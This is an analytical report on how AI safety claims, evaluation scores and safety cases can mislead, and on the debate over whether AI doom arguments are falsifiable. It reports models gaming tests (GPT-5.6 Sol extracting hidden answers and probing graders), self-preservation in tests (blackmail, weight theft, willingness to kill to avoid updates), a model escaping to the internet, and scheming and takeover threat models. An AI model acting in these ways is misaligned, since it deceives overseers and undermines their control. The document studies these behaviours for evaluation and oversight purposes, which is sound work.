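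TNW's headline overcorrects by crediting the harness instead of the model. With the same harness, Astra scored eight times as high as Sol. When OpenAI gave Sol similar help with its memory, Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games. Those games differ from the ones in the table, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that both the model and the harness made a large difference.

Astra's two scores are both correct, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the adapter to find out how well a model does with the features its maker built for it. The adapter is the better guide for an inability claim, because an attacker would use whatever harness worked best. Even the adapter score may understate what a model can do. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, completed every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

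According to TNW, OpenAI also used the high score to declare the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but is "not claiming that it is AGI", because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. The AGI claim is about a different property from the one the games test, so the score would not justify it whichever harness was used.

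The right score sometimes depends on which danger a claim is about. TNW, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI revised Sol's score on the ExploitBench test from 5.5% to 11.5% after publication. The higher score came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy. A claim about misuse by customers could reasonably use the lower score, but a claim about what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model would need the higher one.

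### Eleven hours or more than 270

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task would take a person, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained. METR had to decide how to score the runs in which Sol cheated.

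| How METR scores a cheating run | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (the run is discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The same model's horizon is either about a day and a half or nearly seven weeks of working time, depending on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, passes three by cheating and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if we discard the cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, so it is below 16 hours under METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, and above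 16 hours under the other two.

Discarding the suspect runs removes the most data from the tasks on which the model cheats most, so it is not a neutral compromise. For Sol, it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is one reason the confidence interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

Whether a scoring rule is appropriate depends on the claim. If a developer claims that a model cannot do a software engineer's job, it makes sense to count cheating as failure, because stealing the answer does not show that the model could have written the program. But the same rule would be a serious mistake if the claim is that the model cannot escape from its test environment. Finding hidden files and exploiting a grader are closely related to the skill of escaping, yet the rule would count them as failures and therefore as evidence that the model cannot escape.

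METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Citing "METR's 11.3 hours" as the reason for this conclusion would give it support that METR does not claim.

### When the developer rewrites the threshold

A statement that a model is "below the threshold" can also change meaning when the developer rewrites the threshold. Google revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* between September 2025 and April 2026. Both versions define critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without safeguards. They also define alert thresholds, which should warn Google before a model reaches a critical level.

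| Subject | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal uses that need adequate deployment safeguards once a model reaches a critical level for AI research | "large scale internal deployment" | "high-risk internal deployment" |
| What Google may do if a model reaches an alert threshold but is still far from the critical level | Add further capability assessments | Update the alert threshold, if the risks remain acceptable |
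| Requirements for accepting the risk at a critical level | Introduced with "if, for example" | Introduced with "if" |

Google DeepMind (2025) explained the original wording about internal use by noting that large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities can also pose risks. The new wording better identifies the dangerous cases. If five engineers give a model access to critical systems, the deployment is small but risky, and only version 3.1 clearly covers it. But outsiders could check a claim about scale more easily than one about risk, because they would only need to know how many people used the model.

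The change to the alert threshold matters more for falsifiability. Suppose the alert is set at a score of 30% and a model scores 35%. Under Google's older text, the company would assess the model more closely and might add tests. Under the newer text, it could also raise the threshold to 45%. If the next model scored 40%, Google could truthfully say that this model had not reached the alert threshold, even though it scored higher than the model that triggered the alert. Raising the threshold may be justified if experts find that the test was too easy, but readers need to know the old threshold to understand Google's statement about the second model.

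Not all the changes made the framework looser. Replacing "if, for example" with "if" turned a list of examples into a list of requirements, and Google also added the lower "tracked" levels for some risks. The danger it named also became broader. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* summarises the February 2025 version as covering "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well to hide different aims. Version 3.0 referred to "misalignment", which also includes models that have the wrong aims without hiding them.

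An earlier Anthropic policy, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, had a single AI research threshold that a model could reach either by fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher or by dramatically speeding up progress. Anthropic later split this threshold into two levels, each with its own safeguards. Under the older policy, "the model has not reached the AI research threshold" ruled out both abilities. Since the split, the same statement could rule out only one, and it is ambiguous unless the developer specifies which level it means.

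### "Scheming" and the chimpanzees

Words for mental states make equivocation especially easy. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. They warn scheming researchers not to repeat these mistakes.

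The best-known anecdote is about Washoe, a chimpanzee who signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. She might have invented a name for the swan, or she might have signed about the water and then about the bird. Only the first interpretation suggests a human-like use of language. Similarly, a transcript in which a model deceives its overseer might show a model pursuing its own aims, or one following a prompt that told it to reach a goal at any cost. In DeepMind's stealth tests, the testers supplied the harmful objective. Success would show that the model could act covertly. Calling this "scheming" would add a claim about the model's motives, which the tests did not examine.

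One reply is that researchers can define such words by behaviour. METR, for example, defines "cheating" as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. Two people can apply this definition to a log without agreeing on whether the model meant to deceive anyone. The everyday word still suggests intent, though. METR also notes that prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

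In September 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research measured "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule, as a proxy for scheming. The experiments showed that covert actions became less common, but OpenAI called its post about the work *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*. Whether scheming also became less common depends on how good the proxy is.

A second defence of mental vocabulary is that it helps people make predictions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that we can often predict a chess computer's next move by treating it as if it wanted to win, whatever is happening inside it. If "scheming" is useful in the same way, it should help us make predictions that "following the prompt" does not. For example, a scheming model should misbehave less when it believes someone is watching, and should keep pursuing the same aim after testers remove the instruction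 that suggested it. Summerfield and colleagues' criticism is strongest where researchers use the word without testing any such prediction.

### Terms borrowed from engineering

Khlaaf and Myers West make a related charge about "safety case" and other terms from safety engineering. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (April 2025), they accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism". They argue that the companies keep the engineers' terms but replace the methods behind them, so an official who approves military systems may think a model has met a standard when it has not.

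"Red-teaming" is one of their examples. In cybersecurity, it means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, it often means trying to make a model produce harmful output, which does not test the organisation's response. They also object that an earlier DeepMind framework used a safety case to set a target for robustness. In engineering, society first decides how much risk it will accept, and the safety case must then show that the system meets that limit. If developers also set the target, they are deciding how many deaths are acceptable.

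Feakins and colleagues find a similar problem in the argument for using safety cases in AI. Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues both pointed to the use of safety cases in other industries. That record supports the AI version only if it keeps the methods that made safety cases useful elsewhere. Otherwise, the argument uses "safety case" in two different senses. Feakins and colleagues also found that one published AI example went directly from evidence to the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack, without the connecting argument that this report calls a warrant.

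The defence is that AI developers have to rely more on testing than aircraft engineers do, so the methods have to change. The critics accept part of this. Khlaaf and Myers West say that new technologies require engineers to adapt existing methods, and Feakins and colleagues support developing new techniques for frontier AI. The two sides disagree about how much a method can change before its old name becomes misleading.

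The answer should depend on what people infer from the name "safety case", which will lead a regulator to expect an argument about a particular use in a particular setting. Google's 2025 definition requires an assessable argument that severe risks "have been reduced to an appropriate level". This meets the objection about targets better than the wording Khlaaf and Myers West criticised, because the case must now show that the reduction has been achieved. But the definition does not mention the setting, so a reader could still apply the conclusion too widely.

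Even when developers use the engineers' methods in full and their terms correctly, Khlaaf and Myers West's question about who decides what is safe enough remains open. Barrett and colleagues, whose team included safety engineers, built their trial case with an established notation and required the chance of unacceptable harm to be below 1 in 10,000 over three months. They acknowledge that they had not derived this number from anything.

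Their criticism is weaker where they dismiss worries about models' dangerous abilities as speculative. They wrote more than a year before AI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Since that attack, whether a model can break out of its environment has been an ordinary question about a hazard, even by the engineers' definition.

### When a falsehood is harmless

Every safety case involves some change between test and conclusion, because all models and theories simplify, so such a change is not always a fault. Barrett and colleagues use the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of a "felicitous falsehood" to separate useful simplifications from dangerous ones. A felicitous falsehood is a deliberately inaccurate description that helps people understand something because of what it leaves out. Physicists speak of frictionless surfaces, for example, to make the other forces easier to see. An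 ordinary assumption, by contrast, may turn out to be true.

According to Barrett and colleagues, people working with well-understood systems know, and can check, how far a simplification departs from the truth and when it fails. For example, after 300 trials without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, while the exact bound is 0.994%. The error is tiny and makes the estimate more cautious.

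The rule also treats the trials as independent, which can be a much larger error. Suppose testers run 3,000 clean trials, but their prompts come in groups of ten near-copies. They may have learned only as much as they would from 300 independent trials, so the bound would be 1% instead of 0.1%. Either bound is good enough if the safety case needs a failure rate below 5%, but if it needs a rate below 0.5%, assuming independence makes inadequate evidence look sufficient.

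Barrett and colleagues tested four simplifications inherited from DeepMind's case:

- An AI's stealth is equivalent to a person's.
- Oversight works as well on AI as it does on people.
- Situational awareness consists of exactly three components.
- A model without stealth and situational awareness lacks the ability to cause unacceptable harm.

None of the four qualified as a felicitous falsehood. The team turned three into defeaters for lack of evidence, and had already replaced the fourth. The claim that "oversight works as well on AI" is inaccurate, as the frictionless surface is, but nobody knows how large its error is or whether it matters to the decision. A safety case that relies on such a claim uses evidence about people in place of evidence about AI, and its conclusion reads as if someone had tested the AI.

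They were more generous to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superintelligence. They accepted that it is felicitous to model AI systems trained by reinforcement learning as having the goal of seeking power. They cited theory and some evidence that this model is "true enough", but nobody has measured its error either.

Whether it is harmless to assume that a model seeks power depends on the argument that uses the assumption. In a control argument, developers who assume this will prepare for the worst, and if they are wrong, they have wasted some effort on safeguards. In an argument that superintelligence would cause a catastrophe, the same assumption directly supports the conclusion. Moving from "we should model it as seeking power" to "it will seek power" turns a precaution into a prediction, which needs its own evidence.

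## Are arguments that AI is dangerous falsifiable?

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that nobody can test this theory. The three have an interest in the answer, because they founded the AI company Mechanize and, as their essay notes at the start, critics expect their work to destroy the world.

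They think a prediction about superintelligence is credible only if it follows from a theory with evidence behind it. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from an existing hostile superintelligence, but they call a theory of how training shapes AI "functionally unfalsifiable" if it has testable consequences only for future superintelligences. By their count, the book's chapter on why AI systems would end up with the wrong aims contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented AI called Mink, but almost no research on real models. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easy it would be to make today's language models friendly, and later said their theory had always allowed for it.

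Barnett and colleagues also argue that the theory has failed. They say it "would most naturally predict" AI plotting to kill everyone, but the millions of people who use AI every day rarely, if ever, catch it doing so. This conflicts with the complaint that the theory predicts nothing about current models, unless Yudkowsky and Soares started with a testable theory and adjusted it when models behaved well. We can check their writing to see whether they did.

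### The argument about testing

Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into a time before AI systems can kill everyone or resist correction, and a time after. "Ideas and theories can only be tested before the gap," they write in the book, but they have to work after it, on the first try. An online supplement to the book, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, gives the reasoning, which has four steps:

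1. Developers can safely test only systems that have no realistic option of killing everyone.
2. A superintelligence would have that option and know it.
3. Any inference from the tested systems to the superintelligence therefore relies on an untested theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable.
4. If the inference is wrong, nobody gets a second attempt.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare building an AI that could seize power to making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. You could make Bob mock dictator of a town first, but the townspeople could still beat him up, so his good behaviour there would reveal little about what he would do with an army. Developers might instead trick a weak AI into believing that it could seize power. They answer that an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than one that really could, and that being told about a weapon is different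 from building one.

Some people call the argument that AI is dangerous unscientific. Its proponents reply that designers of space probes also have to succeed on the first try. Those engineers sometimes do because they have robust tools and strong predictive theories, which AI researchers lack.

This argument is about transfer, and evidence could count against it. If a theory correctly forecast how behaviour changes over several generations of models, that would give some support, though weaker, to an inference about a system with a real chance to take over.

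Barnett and colleagues dispute the claim that there will be only one attempt. They point to a continuum between an agent with no power and one that could easily take over the world. Microsoft falls in between because it would be hard to shut down but could not conquer humanity. If AI systems pass through that range, developers can see problems and correct them. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* also finds no sign of a single fatal threshold in our experience with AI so far. A commenter on that review adds that tested and untested conditions can differ and still be alike in the ways that matter. For instance, a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

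These objections make a sudden failure less likely, but gradual progress gives no warning if an AI conceals its aims until it can win. The time available to work on near-human systems also matters. One commenter discussing *The Problem*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares's institute sets out its case for extinction risk, guessed that three years of such work would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

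Even if all four steps are right, they show only that nobody can currently justify confidence in a superintelligence, not that it would kill us. Similarly, the weakness of the mock test does not show that Bob would be a tyrant. To conclude that a superintelligence would kill us, Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate claim about what AI systems will want.

### Alien drives or human ones?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that training gives AIs strange drives that match what developers want only under ordinary conditions. They base this on an analogy with evolution, which "trained" people to pass on their genes. Human desires served that end well until people invented birth control.

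Barnett and colleagues think the analogy between evolution and training fails. Evolution can shape behaviour only through genes, which contain nothing that an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly. They think training is closer to how a child learns. Someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too, so "you do get what you train for". A commenter under the essay objects that developers can change the parameters only through a simple scoring rule and a simple update rule, which gives them little fine control.

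The phrase "what you train for" can mean what developers reward or what they want. After an update in 2025, ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic. If the training rewarded answers that users liked, OpenAI got what it rewarded but not what it wanted. Barnett and colleagues could count the sycophancy as training working predictably, while Yudkowsky and Soares could count it as training going wrong.

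The two sides also disagree about the evidence in another of the book's supplements, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* It lists six kinds of misbehaviour, including an early version of Claude Opus 4 trying to write self-spreading malware, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say these cases look just like what a theory of alien drives predicts. Barnett and colleagues say that all of them are human behaviours, noting that Hitler was a person. S.K.'s point-by-point defence of the book, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, offers a less human example, an obsession with spirals in several models. S.K. adds that human drives would be little comfort, because people have committed genocide.

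Neither side said in advance which behaviours would count as alien, so the list can't show which side is right. The list is good evidence against the view that developers can easily make AI reliably nice, whatever we call the drives, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would want something incompatible with human survival.

Good behaviour raises the opposite problem. Yudkowsky and Soares call it weak evidence, because developers train models to seem friendly. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the book's website, warns that an AI that acts nice 95% of the time is not necessarily "95 percent nice". Barnett and colleagues reply that one could equally suspect a coworker who brings cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone. They are right that the possibility of a bad motive is not evidence of one. But we trust coworkers partly because we have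 long experience of people who could have poisoned us and did not, and nobody has such experience with AI systems that could take over the world.

Yudkowsky and Soares can treat good behaviour as weaker evidence than bad behaviour, but they must give it some weight. Suppose their theory gives each new model a 20% chance of causing a shocking incident, and the rival theory gives it 2%. One incident would multiply the odds of their theory by ten, while one model without an incident would multiply them by about 0.82. If the models were independent, ten in a row without an incident would cut the odds to about an eighth of their starting value, almost cancelling the effect of one incident. Yudkowsky and Soares have published no such figures, so readers can't tell how many years of good behaviour would change their minds.

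### Four predictions about earlier systems

One defence of the theory is that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. Most people can predict that they will lose to a top chess program without knowing which moves it will make. But they know this from thousands of earlier games. Also, a theory that predicts an outcome usually predicts some of what happens before it. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where the asteroid will be next month.

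People worried about AI have made some predictions of this kind. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves from being switched off. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that a hostile AI would behave well while it was weak. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, a model automates AI research, and its misalignment goes unnoticed because nobody can read its reasoning. The same year, Barnett and colleagues optimistically predicted that developers would be able to find and fix problems as AI systems gained power.

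| Prediction | Evidence up to 2026 | Why it does not settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems will resist being switched off (Omohundro) | In an Anthropic test, nine of ten models showed a willingness to kill a person to avoid an update. | Anthropic invented the scenario, and the models may have been playing a role. |
| A hostile AI will behave well while it is weak (Bostrom) | Gemini models usually behaved more safely when they recognised a test. | Models without hostile aims might do the same. |
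| People will be unable to read the reasoning of AI systems that automate research (*AI 2027*) | OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. | Harder to monitor does not mean unreadable. |
| Developers will find and fix problems as AI gains power (Barnett and colleagues) | OpenAI's new monitor caught a model that had reached the internet within 15 minutes. | The model could not prevent OpenAI from correcting it. |

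The nine models are weaker evidence for Omohundro's prediction than they appear. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 generally preferred ethical ways of preserving itself. It sometimes tried to blackmail people or steal its weights when it had no ethical option and had been instructed to consider the consequences for its goals. These actions were rare and hard to elicit in the final version, although more common than in earlier models.

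Bostrom's prediction is the hardest to test, because a friendly AI would behave well too. Researchers could give models increasingly convincing opportunities to seize power and see whether misbehaviour increases. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that a model fooled by a fake opportunity is not the one that matters. If that objection holds, it weakens both good behaviour as evidence against their theory and misbehaviour as evidence for it.

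*AI 2027* comes closest to a fair test because it names a condition that would change its forecast. As S.K. notes, it says its story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if the first systems to automate AI research still reasoned in mostly faithful English. Developers can check whether they do as they hand more research over to models.

Optimists and pessimists can both find support in the incidents of 2026. Optimists can point to the better monitoring OpenAI built after the attack on Hugging Face, and pessimists to the isolation failure that followed. Both can cite GPT-6.1 Astra, since tests stopped its release but it was less well aligned than its predecessor. Barnett and colleagues had cited the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as evidence that repeated correction makes models more controllable. The incidents support their claim that developers can find and patch problems in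 current systems, but also show that newer models are not always safer.

Both sides can also cite as evidence an experiment known as emergent misalignment. Researchers fine-tuned language models to write flawed code, and the models also began to declare themselves Nazis and behave badly in other ways. The result is alarming because a narrow change in training had broad effects, but it is also encouraging because training a model to be good in one respect might make it good in others. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the result "a positive update, albeit a minor one", which is evidence against the charge that they treat every result as support for their theory. But they doubt that the model's idea of goodness is the right one, or that it would still guide a much more capable model. These doubts protect the theory from such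 results unless Yudkowsky and Soares say how a model would have to behave to show that its good values would last.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* has a similar weakness. It reports that models in commercial use have developed serious misalignment, including after learning to cheat in training, but calls the problem so far the "easy version". Solving the easy version would not refute the claim that a hard one is coming. To make that claim testable, someone would have to say what the hard version will look like and when it should appear.

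Some successful predictions give little reason to favour one side over the other. Models now often cheat on their tasks, but researchers knew long before the current debate that learning systems exploit badly chosen rewards. A commenter under the essay by Barnett and colleagues cites a 1998 paper on a simulated bicycle that rode in circles because it earned rewards for heading towards a goal and no penalty for moving away. Barnett and colleagues also consider cheating a plausible future risk, so METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than other public models fits both theories.

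### The optimists' forecasts

The claim that repeated correction will be enough is also about untested systems. Correction has worked on models that could not resist it, and Barnett and colleagues infer that it will keep working on models that can resist it in some circumstances. The inference is reasonable if those models appear gradually and their failures are visible, but it still needs justification, like any inference beyond the tested range.

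In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break arguments about AI from a popular interview podcast into their premises. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what causes what, and seldom about current facts.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, argued that gradual development and countermeasures would keep catastrophic risks manageable. One part of his case has four premises:

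- People will have AI assistants at least as smart as the AI systems that try to persuade them.
- Those assistants will block the attacks, as a spam filter does.
- Past technological breakthroughs have led to countermeasures.
- Advances in AI will spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage.

Of LeCun's claims, only the one about past breakthroughs describes something people have already observed. His opponent in the comparison, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, argued that controlling a superintelligence forever would be like building a perpetual motion machine. The two agree on the current state of the technology but disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. If a theory is unscientific because its main predictions concern systems that do not exist, then both LeCun's and Yampolskiy's theories are unscientific.

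### Who has to prove what?

Whether a claim is testable affects how people could learn more about it, but doesn't settle whether it is true. What they should do in the meantime depends on the burden of proof, which in turn depends on the decision they face.

S.K. writes that anyone who rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's argument must believe that ultrapowerful AI is impossible, that developers can easily align it using tests on weaker systems, or that alignment easily carries over. Someone who believes superintelligence will be safe must believe at least one of these claims. But a person can reject the argument because its premises lack support, without believing any of them.

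S.K. gives the example of a superintelligence with a 20% chance of committing genocide and an 80% chance of creating a utopia. These odds don't show that it is dangerous in the sense of the book's title, since it would probably turn out well, but a 20% chance of genocide is still far too high for a safety case. If the catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as the utopia would be good, the gamble is worth taking only when the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. People who think delay would lead to many deaths might choose a different ratio, but they would still need a reason to believe that the risk was below their limit.

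If every point in Barnett and colleagues' essay were correct, the essay would show only that Yudkowsky and Soares gave no good reason to expect extinction. A developer could not submit it as a safety case, because it contains no evidence about the developer's system and does not explain why that system would be safe.

If every safety case for a superintelligence failed, we still would not know that the system would kill anyone. A regulator can refuse to approve an untested drug without showing that it is poisonous, because patients would bear a risk of unknown size. In the same way, the argument about testing can justify refusing permission to build a superintelligence without establishing that everyone would die.

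A developer should therefore have to show that a system is safe before running it if nobody could reverse its failure. People who want governments to ban such systems worldwide have to show that the risk is too high and that a ban would reduce it, but they don't have to prove that extinction is certain. A critic of a small release that the developer can withdraw should at least name a specific danger.

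Placing the burden of proof on developers works only if some obtainable evidence could meet it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who offer humanity great wealth for an interstellar delivery and will destroy us if it fails. Scientists who knew only Newton's physics would have an enormous record of successful predictions, but their spacecraft would fail near the speed of light. Yudkowsky and Soares want the regulator to refuse the mission because the theory cannot explain a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but they concede that a realistic regulator probably could not tell that refusing was right. Nearly every science has unexplained anomalies, so a regulator that refused whenever one remained would reject nearly every safety case, however good. A developer could meet a more specific demand, such as correctly forecasting how often each of its next five models will break its restrictions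 when given a new kind of opportunity.

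## What should an evaluation report state?

A forecast about a developer's next model can count against the developer only if the developer writes it down beforehand, in enough detail for others to tell whether it came true. The same applies to any safety claim. Outsiders mostly see such claims in evaluation reports, where developers and evaluators publish their results and conclusions. Readers need twelve pieces of information from a report to tell what a developer has claimed and what would refute it.

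| What the report should state | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. The exact claim and the uses it covers | Applying the conclusion to a use nobody examined |
| 2. The model version, tools and safeguards | Crediting the result to a different system |
| 3. The property and its definition | Reading a word such as "safe" more broadly than the testers meant it |
| 4. The tasks and why they represent the property | Taking a test score for the ability itself |
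| 5. How hard the testers tried to bring out the ability | Mistaking a weak attempt for a weak model |
| 6. The scoring rule and every excluded run | Improving a result by counting differently |
| 7. Baselines, such as experts' scores | Calling a score low with nothing to compare it with |
| 8. The uncertainty | Taking chance for a real difference |
| 9. The threshold and the date the developer set it | Moving the threshold to fit the result |
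| 10. Known defeaters | Taking silence for the absence of doubt |
| 11. Conditions under which the claim expires | Relying on an old result for a changed system |
| 12. A log of changed definitions | Comparing two reports that use the same word differently |

Developers could assemble most of this list from existing standards, but none of those standards contains all of it.

### Four existing standards

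McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society before drawing up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the most detailed reporting standard. It has 28 criteria for reporting how models do on chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion, and gets no credit for information that readers would have to look up elsewhere. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for a badly designed test by describing it well enough for outsiders to see its flaws.

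The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a "model report" on each of their most capable models. In it, they explain why the model's risks are acceptable, how large the safety margins are, and under which foreseeable conditions the explanation would no longer hold. They also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so they can't show only favorable transcripts. They have to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the public may see much less than the AI Office.

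*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that developers state which decision a safety case supports, and whether it is a justification for deployment, a sketch of a method or exploratory research. The reviewers were unsure what DeepMind's paper was for, and one sentence stating its purpose would have resolved much of their uncertainty. They also recommend that the developer identify the weakest parts of its argument, the evidence that would overturn the conclusion, and the changes that would invalidate it. If a case is used for deployment, they think its author should be the company rather than named employees, because the company takes responsibility for the release and people find it hard to criticise a colleague's work.

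Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes eight norms for safety research in general:

1. **Transparency.** Researchers register their plans in advance and release code, data and test materials, or explain what they are withholding.
2. **Full reporting.** They publish unfavourable and null results, conflicts of interest, and any access to the model that other people would not get.
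3. **Proportionate claims.** They make no claim stronger than the evidence for it.
4. **Independent verification.** For a major safety claim, at least one outside team tries to show that it is wrong.
5. **Stewardship.** They keep labelled versions of their materials that others can find and rerun.
6. **Organised scepticism.** Attacks by red teams are routine, and researchers publish the resulting criticism.
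7. **Uncertainty accounting.** They keep a register of assumptions, known unknowns and possible failures, together with observations that would refute the claim.
8. **Decision relevance.** They state what a result does and does not imply, when people may rely on it, and what should prompt an update.

All eight requirements apply in full only to claims used to justify deployment or government decisions. Someone doing early conceptual work only needs to label conjectures as such, list the main uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest.

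The four standards cover the twelve items as follows:

| Item | McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | EU model report | DeepMind's reviewers | Navaie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim and scope | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Version, tools, safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| 3. Definition of the property | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| 4. Tasks and why they fit | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
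| 5. Elicitation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| 6. Scoring and exclusions | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| 7. Baselines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Uncertainty | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| 9. Threshold set in advance | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| 10. Known defeaters | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| 11. Expiry conditions | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 12. Log of changed definitions | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |

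The weakest rows are the two meant to stop a developer from changing a claim after the fact. STREAM requires a developer to disclose whether it set its thresholds before or after the test, but can give full marks to one that says it set them afterwards. DeepMind's reviewers ask how a developer chose its thresholds but not when. The EU's Code leaves the criteria for accepting risk to a separate company framework, which the company can revise.

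No standard requires a full log of changed definitions. The EU's Code comes closest by requiring each update to a model report to include a changelog with reasons. But the changelog covers successive versions of a report on one model, and readers are more likely to compare reports on two different models. If a developer narrows its definition of "cyberattack" between those reports, the newer model may appear safer when only the definition has changed.

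Navaie also compares the eight norms with the EU's Code and concludes that a developer could comply fully with the Code and still produce research that scores badly on the norms. The conclusion may be right, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because Navaie cites articles of the AI Act instead of the Code's own requirements for model reports.

### Does the test measure the property?

Even a developer that fully describes its test may have measured the wrong thing. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, borrows five kinds of validity from psychology, where researchers have long argued about what intelligence tests measure. Applied to the invented model that failed 40 intrusion exercises, they raise these questions:

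- **Content validity:** do the exercises cover all the important steps of a break-in, or only the ones that are easy to score?
- **Criterion validity:** do scores on the exercises predict success at something people care about, such as breaking into a realistic practice network?
- **Construct validity:** do the scores reflect intrusion skill, or something else, such as familiarity with the testing software?
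- **External validity:** would the result hold with other tools, networks and users?
- **Consequential validity:** what happens if people act on the score, for example by removing a safeguard?

A claim needs more of this evidence the further it goes beyond the test. In the paper's example, a high score on a mathematics benchmark may be enough to show that a model can solve similar test questions, but concluding that the model can reason in general also requires evidence that the benchmark measures reasoning. In an evaluation report, the developer could name the kinds of validity its claim depends on and give the evidence for each. A developer with no evidence of criterion validity can still report that the model failed the exercises, but not that the model would fail in a real network.

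Construct validity is a main theme of Anthropic's recommendations of 13 November 2026. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as writing that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Anthropic's example is the refusal rate, the share of sensitive requests that a model declines. A model that refused every question about suicide would get a perfect score but fail a user in crisis who needed support or directions to human help. Anthropic therefore wants developers to measure both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones.

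Its other recommendations mostly agree with STREAM. Developers should check automated graders against human experts, report statistical uncertainty, and document their test settings so that others can reproduce the results. Anthropic adds that a result can depend on small design choices, such as the order of the answer options. It also warns that single-prompt tests can miss what happens in longer conversations, so a developer that ran only such tests should limit its claim to single questions. Much of the testing still takes place inside the companies, as Kumari notes, so an outsider can't tell whether a company has followed these recommendations unless it publishes the details.

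### What published reports leave out

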